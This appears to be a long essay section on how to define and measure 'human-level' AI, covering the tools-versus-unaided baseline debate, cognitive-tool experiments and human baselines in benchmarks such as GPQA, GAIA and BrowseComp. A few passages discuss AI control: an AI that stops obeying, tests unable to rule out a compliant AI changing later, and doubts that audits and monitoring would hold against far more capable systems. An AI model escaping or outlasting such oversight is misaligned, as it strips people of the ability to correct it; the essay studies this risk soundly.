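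*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' paper, makes fun of this kind of reasoning by pretending to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. Another is that people have "universal largeness", since they can always stand on a chair or on each other's shoulders. The first argument contains a true statement, but the statement is equally true of a matchbox and a jumbo jet, so it doesn't help determine which is larger than a person.

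If anything, the parody understates the flaw in the original argument. Adding a pilot to a jet always makes the total larger, but adding a doctor to an AI doesn't always raise the AI's test score, as the results on the 35 scans showed.

### Counting only the tools that people control

Fridman replied to Yampolskiy that only fully controllable tools should count. That rule would still count an obedient AI as a tool, however capable it was. For example, an AI might be able to do a year of any scientist's work in an afternoon and always do what it is told. A person using it could do everything it can do, so by Fridman's definition it doesn't exceed human level. If it stopped obeying, it would no longer count as a tool, and it might then exceed human level without having become more capable.

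Under Fridman's rule, even a disobedient AI might not exceed human level, because people with an obedient copy of it could match whatever it did. It would have to be outside people's control and also outperform people using the best AI they do control. The threshold therefore measures how far control has failed, and an AI's ability matters only relative to that of the AI people still control.

This is a defect for anyone trying to forecast employment, because an obedient AI would never cross the threshold, even if it did all of an accountant's work. Such an AI is a greater threat to accountants than a disobedient one, which no firm would want to use.

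Counting AI as a tool may be essential to the comparison for someone worried about catastrophe. Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction between tools and agents later in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He said the people using a tool are responsible for its good or bad effects, whereas an agent can make its own decisions, as a pit bull can decide to harm you. People's chances of stopping a runaway AI would also depend on how much better it was than the AI they still controlled, which is roughly what Fridman's threshold measures.

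But the threshold would be a poor warning even for this purpose, because an AI crosses it only after people have lost control. Yampolskiy also doubts that anyone could show beforehand that an AI is fully controllable. He told Fridman that tests can catch an AI lying, but none can rule out that a well-behaved AI will change later. He added that the damage an AI can do is proportional to its capability. If so, people need to know how capable an AI is while it still obeys them, but Fridman's definition puts every obedient AI in the same class.

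### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for counting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor embrace the conclusion that Yampolskiy calls cheating. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they begin by rejecting the usual picture of intelligence as a line with mice near the bottom, people further up and superintelligent AI far above them. They consider intelligence poorly defined, especially in comparisons between species, and doubt that a single scale could measure it. To judge the effects of AI, they think we should look instead at power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

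Like Krakauer, Narayanan and Kapoor credit the growth of human power to knowledge and tools, not to changes in the body or brain. They write that modern people are in this sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. AI is another such tool, so when AI improves, the people using it become more powerful. They conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think human intelligence is special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own.

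They concede that human abilities have limits, notably speed, and that this is why machines far outperform people at chess. They write that a person teamed with a chess program "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". But they think speed seldom matters so much outside games. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge overall.

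Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, because in many areas chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This claim is stricter than the one about people acting with AI, because an AI could beat the baseline of people with tools. Evidence on both tasks has begun to appear.

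The argument also matters for safety, because if AI will not be much more capable than people using AI, then people have a good chance of keeping control through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor credit people with whatever their tools can do. By that count, people can match machines even at chess, since a player who copies a program's moves plays as well as the program. But when Narayanan and Kapoor concede that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, they must mean people without chess programs. They could not state that concession using only the baseline they recommend. Their case also includes a prediction that people will usually have something to add to what AI can do, which could turn out to be false.

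The case also depends on people staying in control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", which is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. An AI therefore couldn't remove them just by improving its own design. This is a reason to think people might stay in control of very capable AI, but that control would have to hold in practice before AI's gains could safely count as people's own.

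### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The writer Scott Alexander answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress in AI. He applies the parody by Garfinkel and colleagues to Narayanan and Kapoor, and asks whether a person standing on top of a train is larger than either the person or the train. He accepts that such puzzles exist, but says we should still be confident that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, he says, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both.

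This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it is less effective against the claim that power is what matters. A person on a train is no larger but reaches the next city much sooner, and a competitor on foot should take that into account. Alexander says he isn't sure how much of the disagreement depends on this.

He has a better argument against the prediction. He accepts that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. In 2010 they might have thought the same of the best individual amateurs, and in 2020 of teams of them. Putting the limit at today's record, he writes, is like seeing the fastest person run 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of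 light. On control, he agrees that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, but he doubts they would work for long against something much more capable.

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, comes closest to the formal charge. It describes the claim about people acting with AI as "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI also improves the combined unit and so counts for the human. It also disputes that speed is the only serious human limit. Its main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that raised accuracy in predicting protein shapes from about 40% to about 90%. This is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of chess, because earlier researchers had computers and years to work on the problem. But it doesn't refute their way of counting, since a biologist with AlphaFold also gets about 90%.

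The critique's most damaging objection is that AI can use tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are special because they use tools and absorb other intelligences. But an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, can do both, so a general talent for using tools no longer gives people an advantage. If people and AI have the same tools, any advantage people have must come from something else, such as unwritten knowledge, better judgement or the legal authority to sign a contract. Some of these advantages may last a long time.

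Narayanan's position had shifted somewhat by the next year. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) repeated that better AI improves human intelligence as well as AI, but he also described "a race" between people using AI and AI acting alone. Under the earlier way of counting, AI acting alone could at most equal people. Now people could lose. Narayanan thinks they can win for the foreseeable future, but he allowed that this might become impossible in the distant future. He called his goal "co-superintelligence". Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, had already used the word for a plan in which AI systems and human researchers do AI research together and both become more capable.

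People can lose such a race if one of the three premises fails, and Narayanan and Kapoor described how this could happen in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. If a person must approve every decision an AI makes, they wrote, much of the benefit of automation disappears. Either the person starts approving decisions without really checking them, or a competitor with a less safe system wins. In this case, people with AI fall behind AI alone because they have to hand work back and forth.

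Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation and set out its views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capability. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. None of the four theses that summarise their outlook concerns whether AI can be more intelligent than people who use it. A disagreement about open-ended tasks is also easier to settle than one about that question, because researchers can set such tasks and see how AI does.

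### Five rules that would block the cheat

There are several ways to stop a person from winning or tying just by copying, and they give very different results even for the same AI. The table below uses the AI from year 3 of the earlier example, which scores 90. A person with only pencil and paper scores 40.

| Rule | Person's score | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None: people may use the newest AI | 90 | 0 |
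| Pencil and paper only | 40 | 50 |
| No AI tools | 60 | 30 |
| No AI as good as the one under test | 70 | 20 |
| Only the tools of year 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Tool parity, with ordinary software for both | 60 | 30 |

Yampolskiy's rule of pencil and paper is the simplest to enforce, since pencil and paper can't supply answers. It also sets the lowest threshold. By this standard, a spreadsheet beats people at bookkeeping, and AI can pass human level on a task long before it could replace anyone who does that task for a living. For some work, such as microchip design, there is no sensible human score because nobody now does it on paper.

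Allowing ordinary software but no AI is closer to how people worked until recently, but someone has to decide what counts as AI. Translation programs and spam filters use machine learning, and many people have relied on them for years. If the examiner allows such narrow AI, the comparison becomes a cheat again in many fields. For example, a person with a chess program can't lose to that program at chess. If the examiner bans all of it, people have to work without tools they would hardly think of as AI.

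A narrower rule would ban only the AI under test and anything equally good. It would have to ban the equally good systems too, because otherwise a person could copy from a rival company's model with the same score. But AI systems are good at different things, so the examiner would need a separate list of banned systems for each task and could draw it up only after testing them all. The rule also reverses the original bias. Since every permitted AI is worse at the task than A, anyone who only copies from one must lose to A. People can match A only by adding enough of their own to make up the difference. As in year 4 of the earlier example, whether last year's AI is allowed can also depend on whether this year's is any better.

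A dated baseline avoids this by fixing the tools at a chosen year, and a few official and legal documents have adopted versions of it. Because the threshold doesn't move, it is the best of these rules for measuring progress over many years. Its main drawback is that the human side gradually has to be reconstructed. To find out in 2035 what people could do with the tools of 2020, researchers would need old software, a copy of the web from before chatbots filled it with text, and participants who still knew how to work that way. They would also have to justify the year, since a 2024 cutoff would allow that year's chatbots and set a much higher bar than a 2020 cutoff.

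Tool parity doesn't by itself stop the person from copying the AI's answers. If the AI may call a second copy of itself, parity requires that the person may use the AI too. The rule works only if the AI being tested is excluded from the shared tools, so somebody must still decide what those tools include. Parity does prevent a comparison in which only the AI has tools. But a person needs a screen and a mouse to use a spreadsheet, while an AI can send it thousands of instructions directly.

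### Would the result be worse without the person?

Researchers could instead let people use the newest AI and check whether they contribute anything, by giving the same tasks to the AI alone and to people working with it. If the joint score is higher, the people added something the AI lacked. If the scores are equal, removing the people would not change the result, and if the joint score is lower, the people made the result worse.

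This test makes the tie informative. Under the original argument, a person who used A for one minor calculation and a person who copied everything from A could both tie with it. Removing the person distinguishes the two cases, because the results stay the same without the copier. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own description, chess is a case where the person is no longer needed. The test also fits the race that Narayanan describes, in which people with AI are winning as long as removing the people would make the results worse.

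This rule requires more data than the others, because human contributions may be small. If A alone answers 90% of questions correctly and people with A answer 92%, researchers would need about 3,200 independent answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. The result also depends on which people take part and how well they know the AI. A beginner might add nothing where an expert would add a great deal, and people might do badly because they trusted the AI when it was wrong.

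Passing the test doesn't show that A is good at anything. If the task is to predict lottery numbers, removing the person makes no difference because neither A nor the person can do it. Researchers therefore also need to know A's own score and, ideally, how people do without A. The person may also make a difference for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, a patient may accept a diagnosis only if a doctor has signed it, however little the doctor changed.

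Removing the person completely is also harder than it sounds, because somebody still has to tell A what to do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced software knows how much of the work is specifying exactly what they want. On a benchmark, the examiner has already done that part by writing the question, so removing the person may not affect the result. In an office, the same person might spend most of the week working out what to ask.

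## Experiments on people with and without tools

Researchers can remove the tool and keep the person, rather than removing the person and keeping the AI. Psychologists and education researchers have done this for decades, and their results bear on two assumptions behind the unaided baseline. The first is that "unaided" describes a definite condition, which an examiner can create by taking people's tools away. The second is that scores with and without a tool measure the same ability, so the same people would do best either way.

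### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, appear to have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone called the single spool *hói*. When they started with ten and took spools away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few" rather than "one".

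Fourteen people, most of the adults in one village, then tried to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. Nine of them also did the last task in the table.

| Where the spools were | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even row, beside the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 |
| In a row that the experimenter then covered | 24 of 56 |
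| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã could match large quantities exactly if they could put one balloon next to each spool, but had trouble when they had to carry the quantity across time or space. When the row of spools was covered, their answers typically varied by about 15%, or slightly more than one balloon for a row of eight. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a "cognitive technology" for remembering an exact quantity, and don't create the idea of one.

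Not everyone accepts this. An earlier study by Peter Gordon had found errors even in the simplest matching task, which Frank and colleagues attributed to batteries rolling about on an uneven surface. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* records that Stanislas Dehaene, who studies how the brain handles number, disbelieved the new result, and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke suggested the experiments may have been biased. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three studies of the Pirahã, argues more strongly that language helps people recognise exact quantities above three in the first place. On either account, someone who knows number words has an advantage that an examiner wouldn't find by checking the desk for tools.

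Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, report that English speakers who are temporarily kept from counting do much the same as the Pirahã on matching tasks. Psychologists usually stop people counting by giving them a second task that occupies their inner speech. So even without physical tools, English speakers normally use counting as a tool on these tasks, and they do noticeably worse without it.

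### An abacus in the head

Some children in India and East Asia learn arithmetic on an abacus, a frame of sliding beads, and then practise until they can move the beads in their imagination. Experts can add long columns of numbers this way about as fast as someone with an electronic calculator. In 2012, Michael Frank and David Barner studied trained children in India and found signs that they hold the imagined abacus in visual memory as a set of separate columns, which would explain how anyone can keep so many beads in mind. Frank and Barner also had people calculate while doing a distracting verbal task, which disrupted ordinary mental arithmetic but had relatively little effect on the practised abacus users.

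In a later trial, Barner, Frank and others randomly assigned 204 young schoolchildren to abacus training or extra standard mathematics lessons, and followed them for three years. The abacus group became better at arithmetic. But according to the British Psychological Society, children who began with weak spatial and working memory did not get the exceptional benefits. The researchers concluded that the method builds on abilities children already have instead of improving them.

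An examiner who takes away a person's wooden abacus can't stop them imagining one. The method that stops English speakers from counting mostly fails on people using an imagined abacus, so no single method prevents everyone from using their mental tools. If the imagined abacus counts as an aid, it is hard to see why memorised times tables and number words should not, in which case adults do almost no arithmetic unaided. Tests usually allow all of these, which is sensible, but it means that a device becomes part of a person's unaided ability once they have practised enough to do without the physical object. "Unaided" then describes the equipment available during the test more than the person's abilities, whether or not tools can be parts of minds.

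### A precise definition of working in one's head

In *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, computer scientists Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala (2020) tried to define exactly what a person can compute without help. They needed the definition to design rules that people could follow in their heads to make passwords that an adversary with a computer could not easily predict. Their model gives a person two memories. Long-term memory is almost unlimited, but it is slow to fill and can't take in anything new during the task. Short-term memory is fast but holds only two or three items, each a pointer to something the person already knows, such as a digit or a word. They measure the effort a task takes by counting the times the person reads from either memory or writes to short-term memory.

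The person may use dice, pencil and paper while learning the rule and memorising a secret key, but must then work entirely in their head. For passwords, Blum and Vempala allow two hours of preparation and one minute for each use.

In one of Blum and Vempala's password schemes, the key assigns a digit to each letter. Their example uses A = 1, B = 2 and so on, keeping only the last digit, so GMAIL becomes 7, 3, 1, 9, 2. The person starts with the final digit, 2, and adds the five digits to it in order, keeping only the last digit after each addition. The running totals are 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4. The person types each total below 5, so the password is 2324. A word of *n* letters takes 5*n* + 3 steps, so GMAIL takes 28. At a third of a second to a second per step, which they consider typical, that is about 9 to 28 seconds.

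In this model, a person cannot hold even the first intermediate result of 317 × 913, which is 317 × 900 = 285,300. Nobody has reason to have memorized that number, so a person must keep it digit by digit, and three pointers are too few. Blum and Vempala make the general point that a person may be able to do each of two calculations but not one after the other, because there is nowhere to keep the first answer.

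Their definition sorts tools by when people use them, so paper is allowed the evening before the task but not during it. The imagined abacus is also allowed, because the training comes first. The rule is clear enough to apply, but its inventors stretch it slightly. They describe one of their schemes as usable, "if only barely", by someone who keeps count on their fingers, even though fingers used this way are a tool outside the head.

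A bigger difficulty is that the two hours cover only the new rule and the new key. The person in the model must already be able to add 4 and 9 and drop the ten, which requires number words and, for most people, several years at school with pencil and paper. A Pirahã adult could not run the scheme after two hours of preparation. With unlimited preparation, though, people can memorize a great deal. Akira Haraguchi learned 100,000 digits of π, and Blum and Vempala calculate that anyone could do the same in 15 years at about 38 minutes a day. They remark that human brains don't improve each year as computers do, except "through improvements in culture".

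Yampolskiy cites this model when he writes about what "computer-unaided humans" can't learn. The model is stricter than that phrase implies, and stricter than allowing the pencil and paper he later mentioned to Fridman.

### Calculators and open books

The second assumption, that scores with and without tools measure the same thing, has been tested longest in school mathematics. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined the results of 53 studies, and a 2003 article by the same researcher covered 54. Students taught with calculators did better at both routine operations and problem-solving if they could also use calculators in the test. When they were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had held students back. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 synthesis of 79 studies also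 found little cause for concern about paper-and-pencil skills, except in the fourth grade, when children are about nine and still learning arithmetic.

These averages don't show whether the same students score highest with and without tools. In *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008) studied the American admissions test for graduate school. They estimated that a calculator would raise the proportion of correct answers by only about four percentage points on the questions where it was likely to matter, and that most questions needed no adjustment. They also expected little or no effect on the differences between men and women or between ethnic groups.

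That suggests the calculator changes little, but it isn't quite evidence about ranking. An average gain of four points could mean that every candidate gains four, or that one in ten gains forty and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, many people would change places even if the gaps between groups stayed the same. The small effect also depends on the questions. Graduate admissions tests contain few long calculations, whereas a test made up of multiplications like 317 × 913 would lose nearly all its difficulty. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, examined this problem when the SAT was about to allow calculators, and looked at questions that become inappropriate once candidates have one.

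Examiners can test people both with and without tools. The main mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what American schoolchildren know, allows calculators on only part of the test (Brookings, 2016). A student who is quick at arithmetic but poor at choosing the right operation can do well on one part and badly on the other, a difference that a single score would hide.

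Open-book exams raise the same problem for memory. Whether allowing books changes how students rank depends largely on the questions and the time limit. If a medical exam asks for the standard dose of a drug, closed-book students have to recall it while open-book students have to find it, so the two versions could easily rank the same class differently. If the exam asks whether the dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys, the book supplies only part of the answer, and the students who understand the subject should do best either way. In an open-book exam with two minutes a question, students who remember the dose keep an advantage that they would lose if everyone had a whole afternoon.

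### Why intelligence tests restrict aids

Intelligence tests restrict aids more than school exams do because many of their tasks measure exactly the ability an aid would replace. In the digit-span task, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it, forwards or backwards. With a pencil, almost everyone could manage twenty digits, and the task would no longer measure memory. People taking the Wechsler tests can't use pencil and paper for the mental arithmetic questions for a similar reason. They do get a pencil for a task in which they copy symbols against the clock, because there the pencil only records the answer.

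Psychologists also need fixed conditions to calculate the scores. An IQ of 115 means that someone did better than about 84% of a reference sample of the same age. If that sample had no calculators and the person being tested has one, the percentage means nothing. Psychologists could give everyone calculators, but they would then have to test a new reference sample, and on some tasks too many people would get full marks for the scores to distinguish them.

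Ability with tools is also real ability. Chollet notes, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that psychologists judge an intelligence test partly by whether it predicts things people value, such as success at school. People use books and computers to succeed at school and at work, so a test taken without tools can be useful because it predicts what people will do with them. But such tests have been checked for this purpose on people, and a machine's score on the same test may not predict anything similar.

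### Taking AI help away again

AI can widen the gap between aided and unaided scores enough to reverse the ranking of whole groups. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which was designed with input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All three groups then took a test without AI.

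In the table, the score of the group without AI is set at 100, and the other scores are calculated from the percentages in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Group | Practice, with any AI allowed | Test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

The students without AI had the lowest practice scores of the three groups but tied for first on the test, so the practice scores alone would have been misleading. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and so learned less. Most students had not mastered the material beforehand, so the trial shows a failure to develop a skill rather than the loss of an existing one. It also covers only one school and uses a model that is now several generations old.

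AI help doesn't always have this effect. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. The help consisted of hints and worked solutions prepared in advance, so nobody could have the chatbot do the exercises for them. This is consistent with the Turkish result, in which the version that gave hints did no harm.

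The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, while the control group solved 74%.

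Part of that gap probably came from how the study excluded participants. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out people who couldn't do fractions. But people with GPT-5 could pass this check without being able to do fractions. The rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left the AI group with more participants who were weak at fractions.

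The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, so that both groups had something removed from the screen before the final problems. The AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. The difference is statistically significant but small, a fifth of a standard deviation, and about a third the size of the first result. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% for the AI group and 89% for the control group.

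Skipped problems explain some, but not all, of the gap between the groups in the first experiment. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group 11%. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71% and the control group 83%. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance. An unaided score therefore partly reflects how hard people are willing to try, and losing a tool may reduce that willingness even if their ability stays the same.

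Liu and colleagues also looked at how people had used the AI in the second experiment. The 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, who also had no AI. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the easy pretest showed no significant difference. Similar differences may separate those who asked for hints from those who asked for answers, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show that asking for answers did harm.

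Testing people on three problems right after the AI is removed can't show whether the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Barcaui that found a lasting drop among undergraduates after coursework with AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies of university students, found no significant difference between short and long periods of AI use. That gives little support to the idea that the harm steadily builds up, but the pooled studies measured learning in many ways, only some of which resemble a test with the AI taken away.

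Doctors, by contrast, had the skill before they had the AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. If the AI caused this drop, the doctors' detection rate without it fell by about a fifth within months.

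However, the study was not a randomised trial, and Liu and colleagues class it with largely correlational evidence. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and doctors may have been busier. The drop is too large to ignore, but testing whether AI caused it would require a trial in which some doctors get the AI and others don't.

### Unaided scores have a history

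All these people took their final test in conditions an examiner would call unaided, or nearly so, but their scores still depended on tools they had used earlier. Number words and abacus training raise later scores, calculators seem to leave most students' scores about the same, and a chatbot that gives answers can lower them.

This affects claims about human level even when nobody in the comparison has a tool. Suppose an AI solves 74% of the final fraction problems in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues. It would be above human level compared with the group that had just used GPT-5, but below it compared with the control group. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, which took the same problems under the same rules and differed only in what they had done in the previous quarter of an hour.

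Yampolskiy's pencil-and-paper rule was meant to keep the human standard fixed while AI improves, but what people can do with pencil and paper may also change. If a generation that grows up with chatbots gets worse at arithmetic on paper, an AI could pass the threshold without improving. If AI tutors teach well, the threshold will rise. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger, and the answer may differ from one skill to another.

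The test date therefore matters as much for an unaided baseline as for one with tools, and researchers should report it along with how much participants normally use calculators and AI for the task. They could also let participants practise without AI first, to see whether a low score reflects a lost skill or just a lack of recent practice. Researchers would be wise to collect these baselines soon, while people who learned the skills without AI are still easy to find.

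## What people and models were allowed to use in AI benchmarks

Six well-known AI benchmarks had different rules about what people could use, so a model that beats the human score has beaten different people, with different aids, depending on the benchmark.

### Six benchmarks

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and web access can hardly have added more than nine points to the non-experts' score. Expertise made a much bigger difference, since the experts scored 31 points higher than the non-experts.

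OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the top model on Artificial Analysis's list in autumn 2026, scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest GPQA questions. Models usually take this test without web search, yet they now outscore people who could use it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

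*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests AI assistants on tasks that are simple in principle but tedious. One question shows a tub of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. A person needs a browser and a little arithmetic to answer it. *GAIA* sorts its questions into three levels by how many steps and tools its annotators used. People took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and about 17 on the most complex, and got 92% right overall. GPT-4 with plugins, which let it browse, read files or run code, got 15% right.

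GPT-4 could not yet choose its own plugins, so the researchers picked them by hand for each question, guessing which abilities it would need. GPT-4 therefore had some human help and still scored far below people. The human score comes from annotators who were also checking whether the questions were fair. Two other people answered each question, and if they disagreed with its writer, the team corrected or dropped the question. 68% of the questions passed unchanged. Removing questions that careful people answer differently probably raises the human score.

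Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. As the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached the reviewers. Models' low early scores were therefore partly a result of this filter.

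The exam has no human baseline score. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote questions in their own fields, and a single professor would presumably fail most of the questions outside their field. A model that does well on the whole exam is therefore performing more like an organisation than a person. The closest thing to a human test was an audit in which students from leading American universities solved a sample of the questions. After discussion with the question writers, the estimated expert disagreement rate was 15.4%. A model scoring well above 85% would probably have to agree with some answers that experts dispute.

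BrowseComp, from OpenAI, tests the ability to find obscure facts online. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) explains that the question writers started from a fact and built a question that made it hard to find but easy to check. They confirmed that several OpenAI models couldn't answer the question and that the answer wasn't on the first page of results for five Google searches. Human testers then had up to two hours per question and could use the web but not an AI assistant. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, they answered 29.2% of the 1,255 questions they tried, and 86.4% of those answers matched the official ones, so they got about 25% right overall.

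Epoch AI, a research group, ran a contest in 2025 on problems from FrontierMath, its hard mathematics benchmark. Teams of four or five mathematics students and specialists had internet access and four and a half hours. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from that spring, did better than the average team but solved fewer problems than the number that at least one team solved. Whether AI had passed people therefore depended on whether it was compared with a typical team or with all the teams combined.

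The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that require almost no stored knowledge, so a search engine or reference book should be of little use. At least two human participants solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, although the average participant missed many. The third version puts the player in an unfamiliar interactive environment and measures how efficiently they learn it. Claude Opus 5 led on that version in August 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

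| Benchmark | What people could use | People's result | What models could use | Models' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | The web, for the non-experts | Experts 65%, non-experts 34% | Usually nothing | 96.3% on the Diamond questions (autumn 2026) |
| GAIA | The web and ordinary software; about 6 to 17 minutes a question | 92% | Browsing, code, file readers | History: 15% (2023), 64.8% (2025) |
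| Humanity's Last Exam | No human test | None | Nothing, or search and code | History: 25.3% without tools (2025). Mid-2026: 59.0% without, 64.5% with |
| BrowseComp | The web, no AI assistant; up to two hours a question | About 25% | Browsing | History: about half (2025). Mid-2026: 88.0% for one agent, 93.3% for several |
| FrontierMath contest | The internet; four and a half hours, in teams | Average team below o4-mini, all teams together above it | Code | History: o4-mini (2025) |
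| ARC-AGI | The puzzle alone | At least two people solved every task of version 2 | Varies by entry | Claude Opus 5 led on version 3 (August 2026) |

The mid-2026 scores are for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and come from a comparison that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. The 2025 GAIA score comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used 165 of GAIA's public questions. That run cost $666, or about $4 a question, which would pay for roughly eight minutes of work at $30 an hour.

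The highest score on BrowseComp came from a group of agents working together, while each human tester worked alone. The single agent's score of 88.0% is the fairer comparison, and it is still more than three times the human score. The two-hour limit may explain part of that gap, since some testers might have found the answer in a third hour, but few employers would pay someone to search that long for a single fact.

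### The same model with and without tools

Developers now often report two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, one with tools and one without. The first two columns of figures below are from R&D World. The last column shows each model's gain from tools as a share of the questions it missed without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of earlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
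| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |

Tools helped all four models. The weakest gained about twice as many points as the strongest, partly because it had more wrong answers to correct. The gains are much more similar as a share of the questions each model missed without tools. Of the top two models, Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but trails it by 0.2 with them, a difference of only about five questions that could easily be chance.

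Anthropic has released two further versions since these models, the latest in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The comparison is still useful because it gives both scores for each model.

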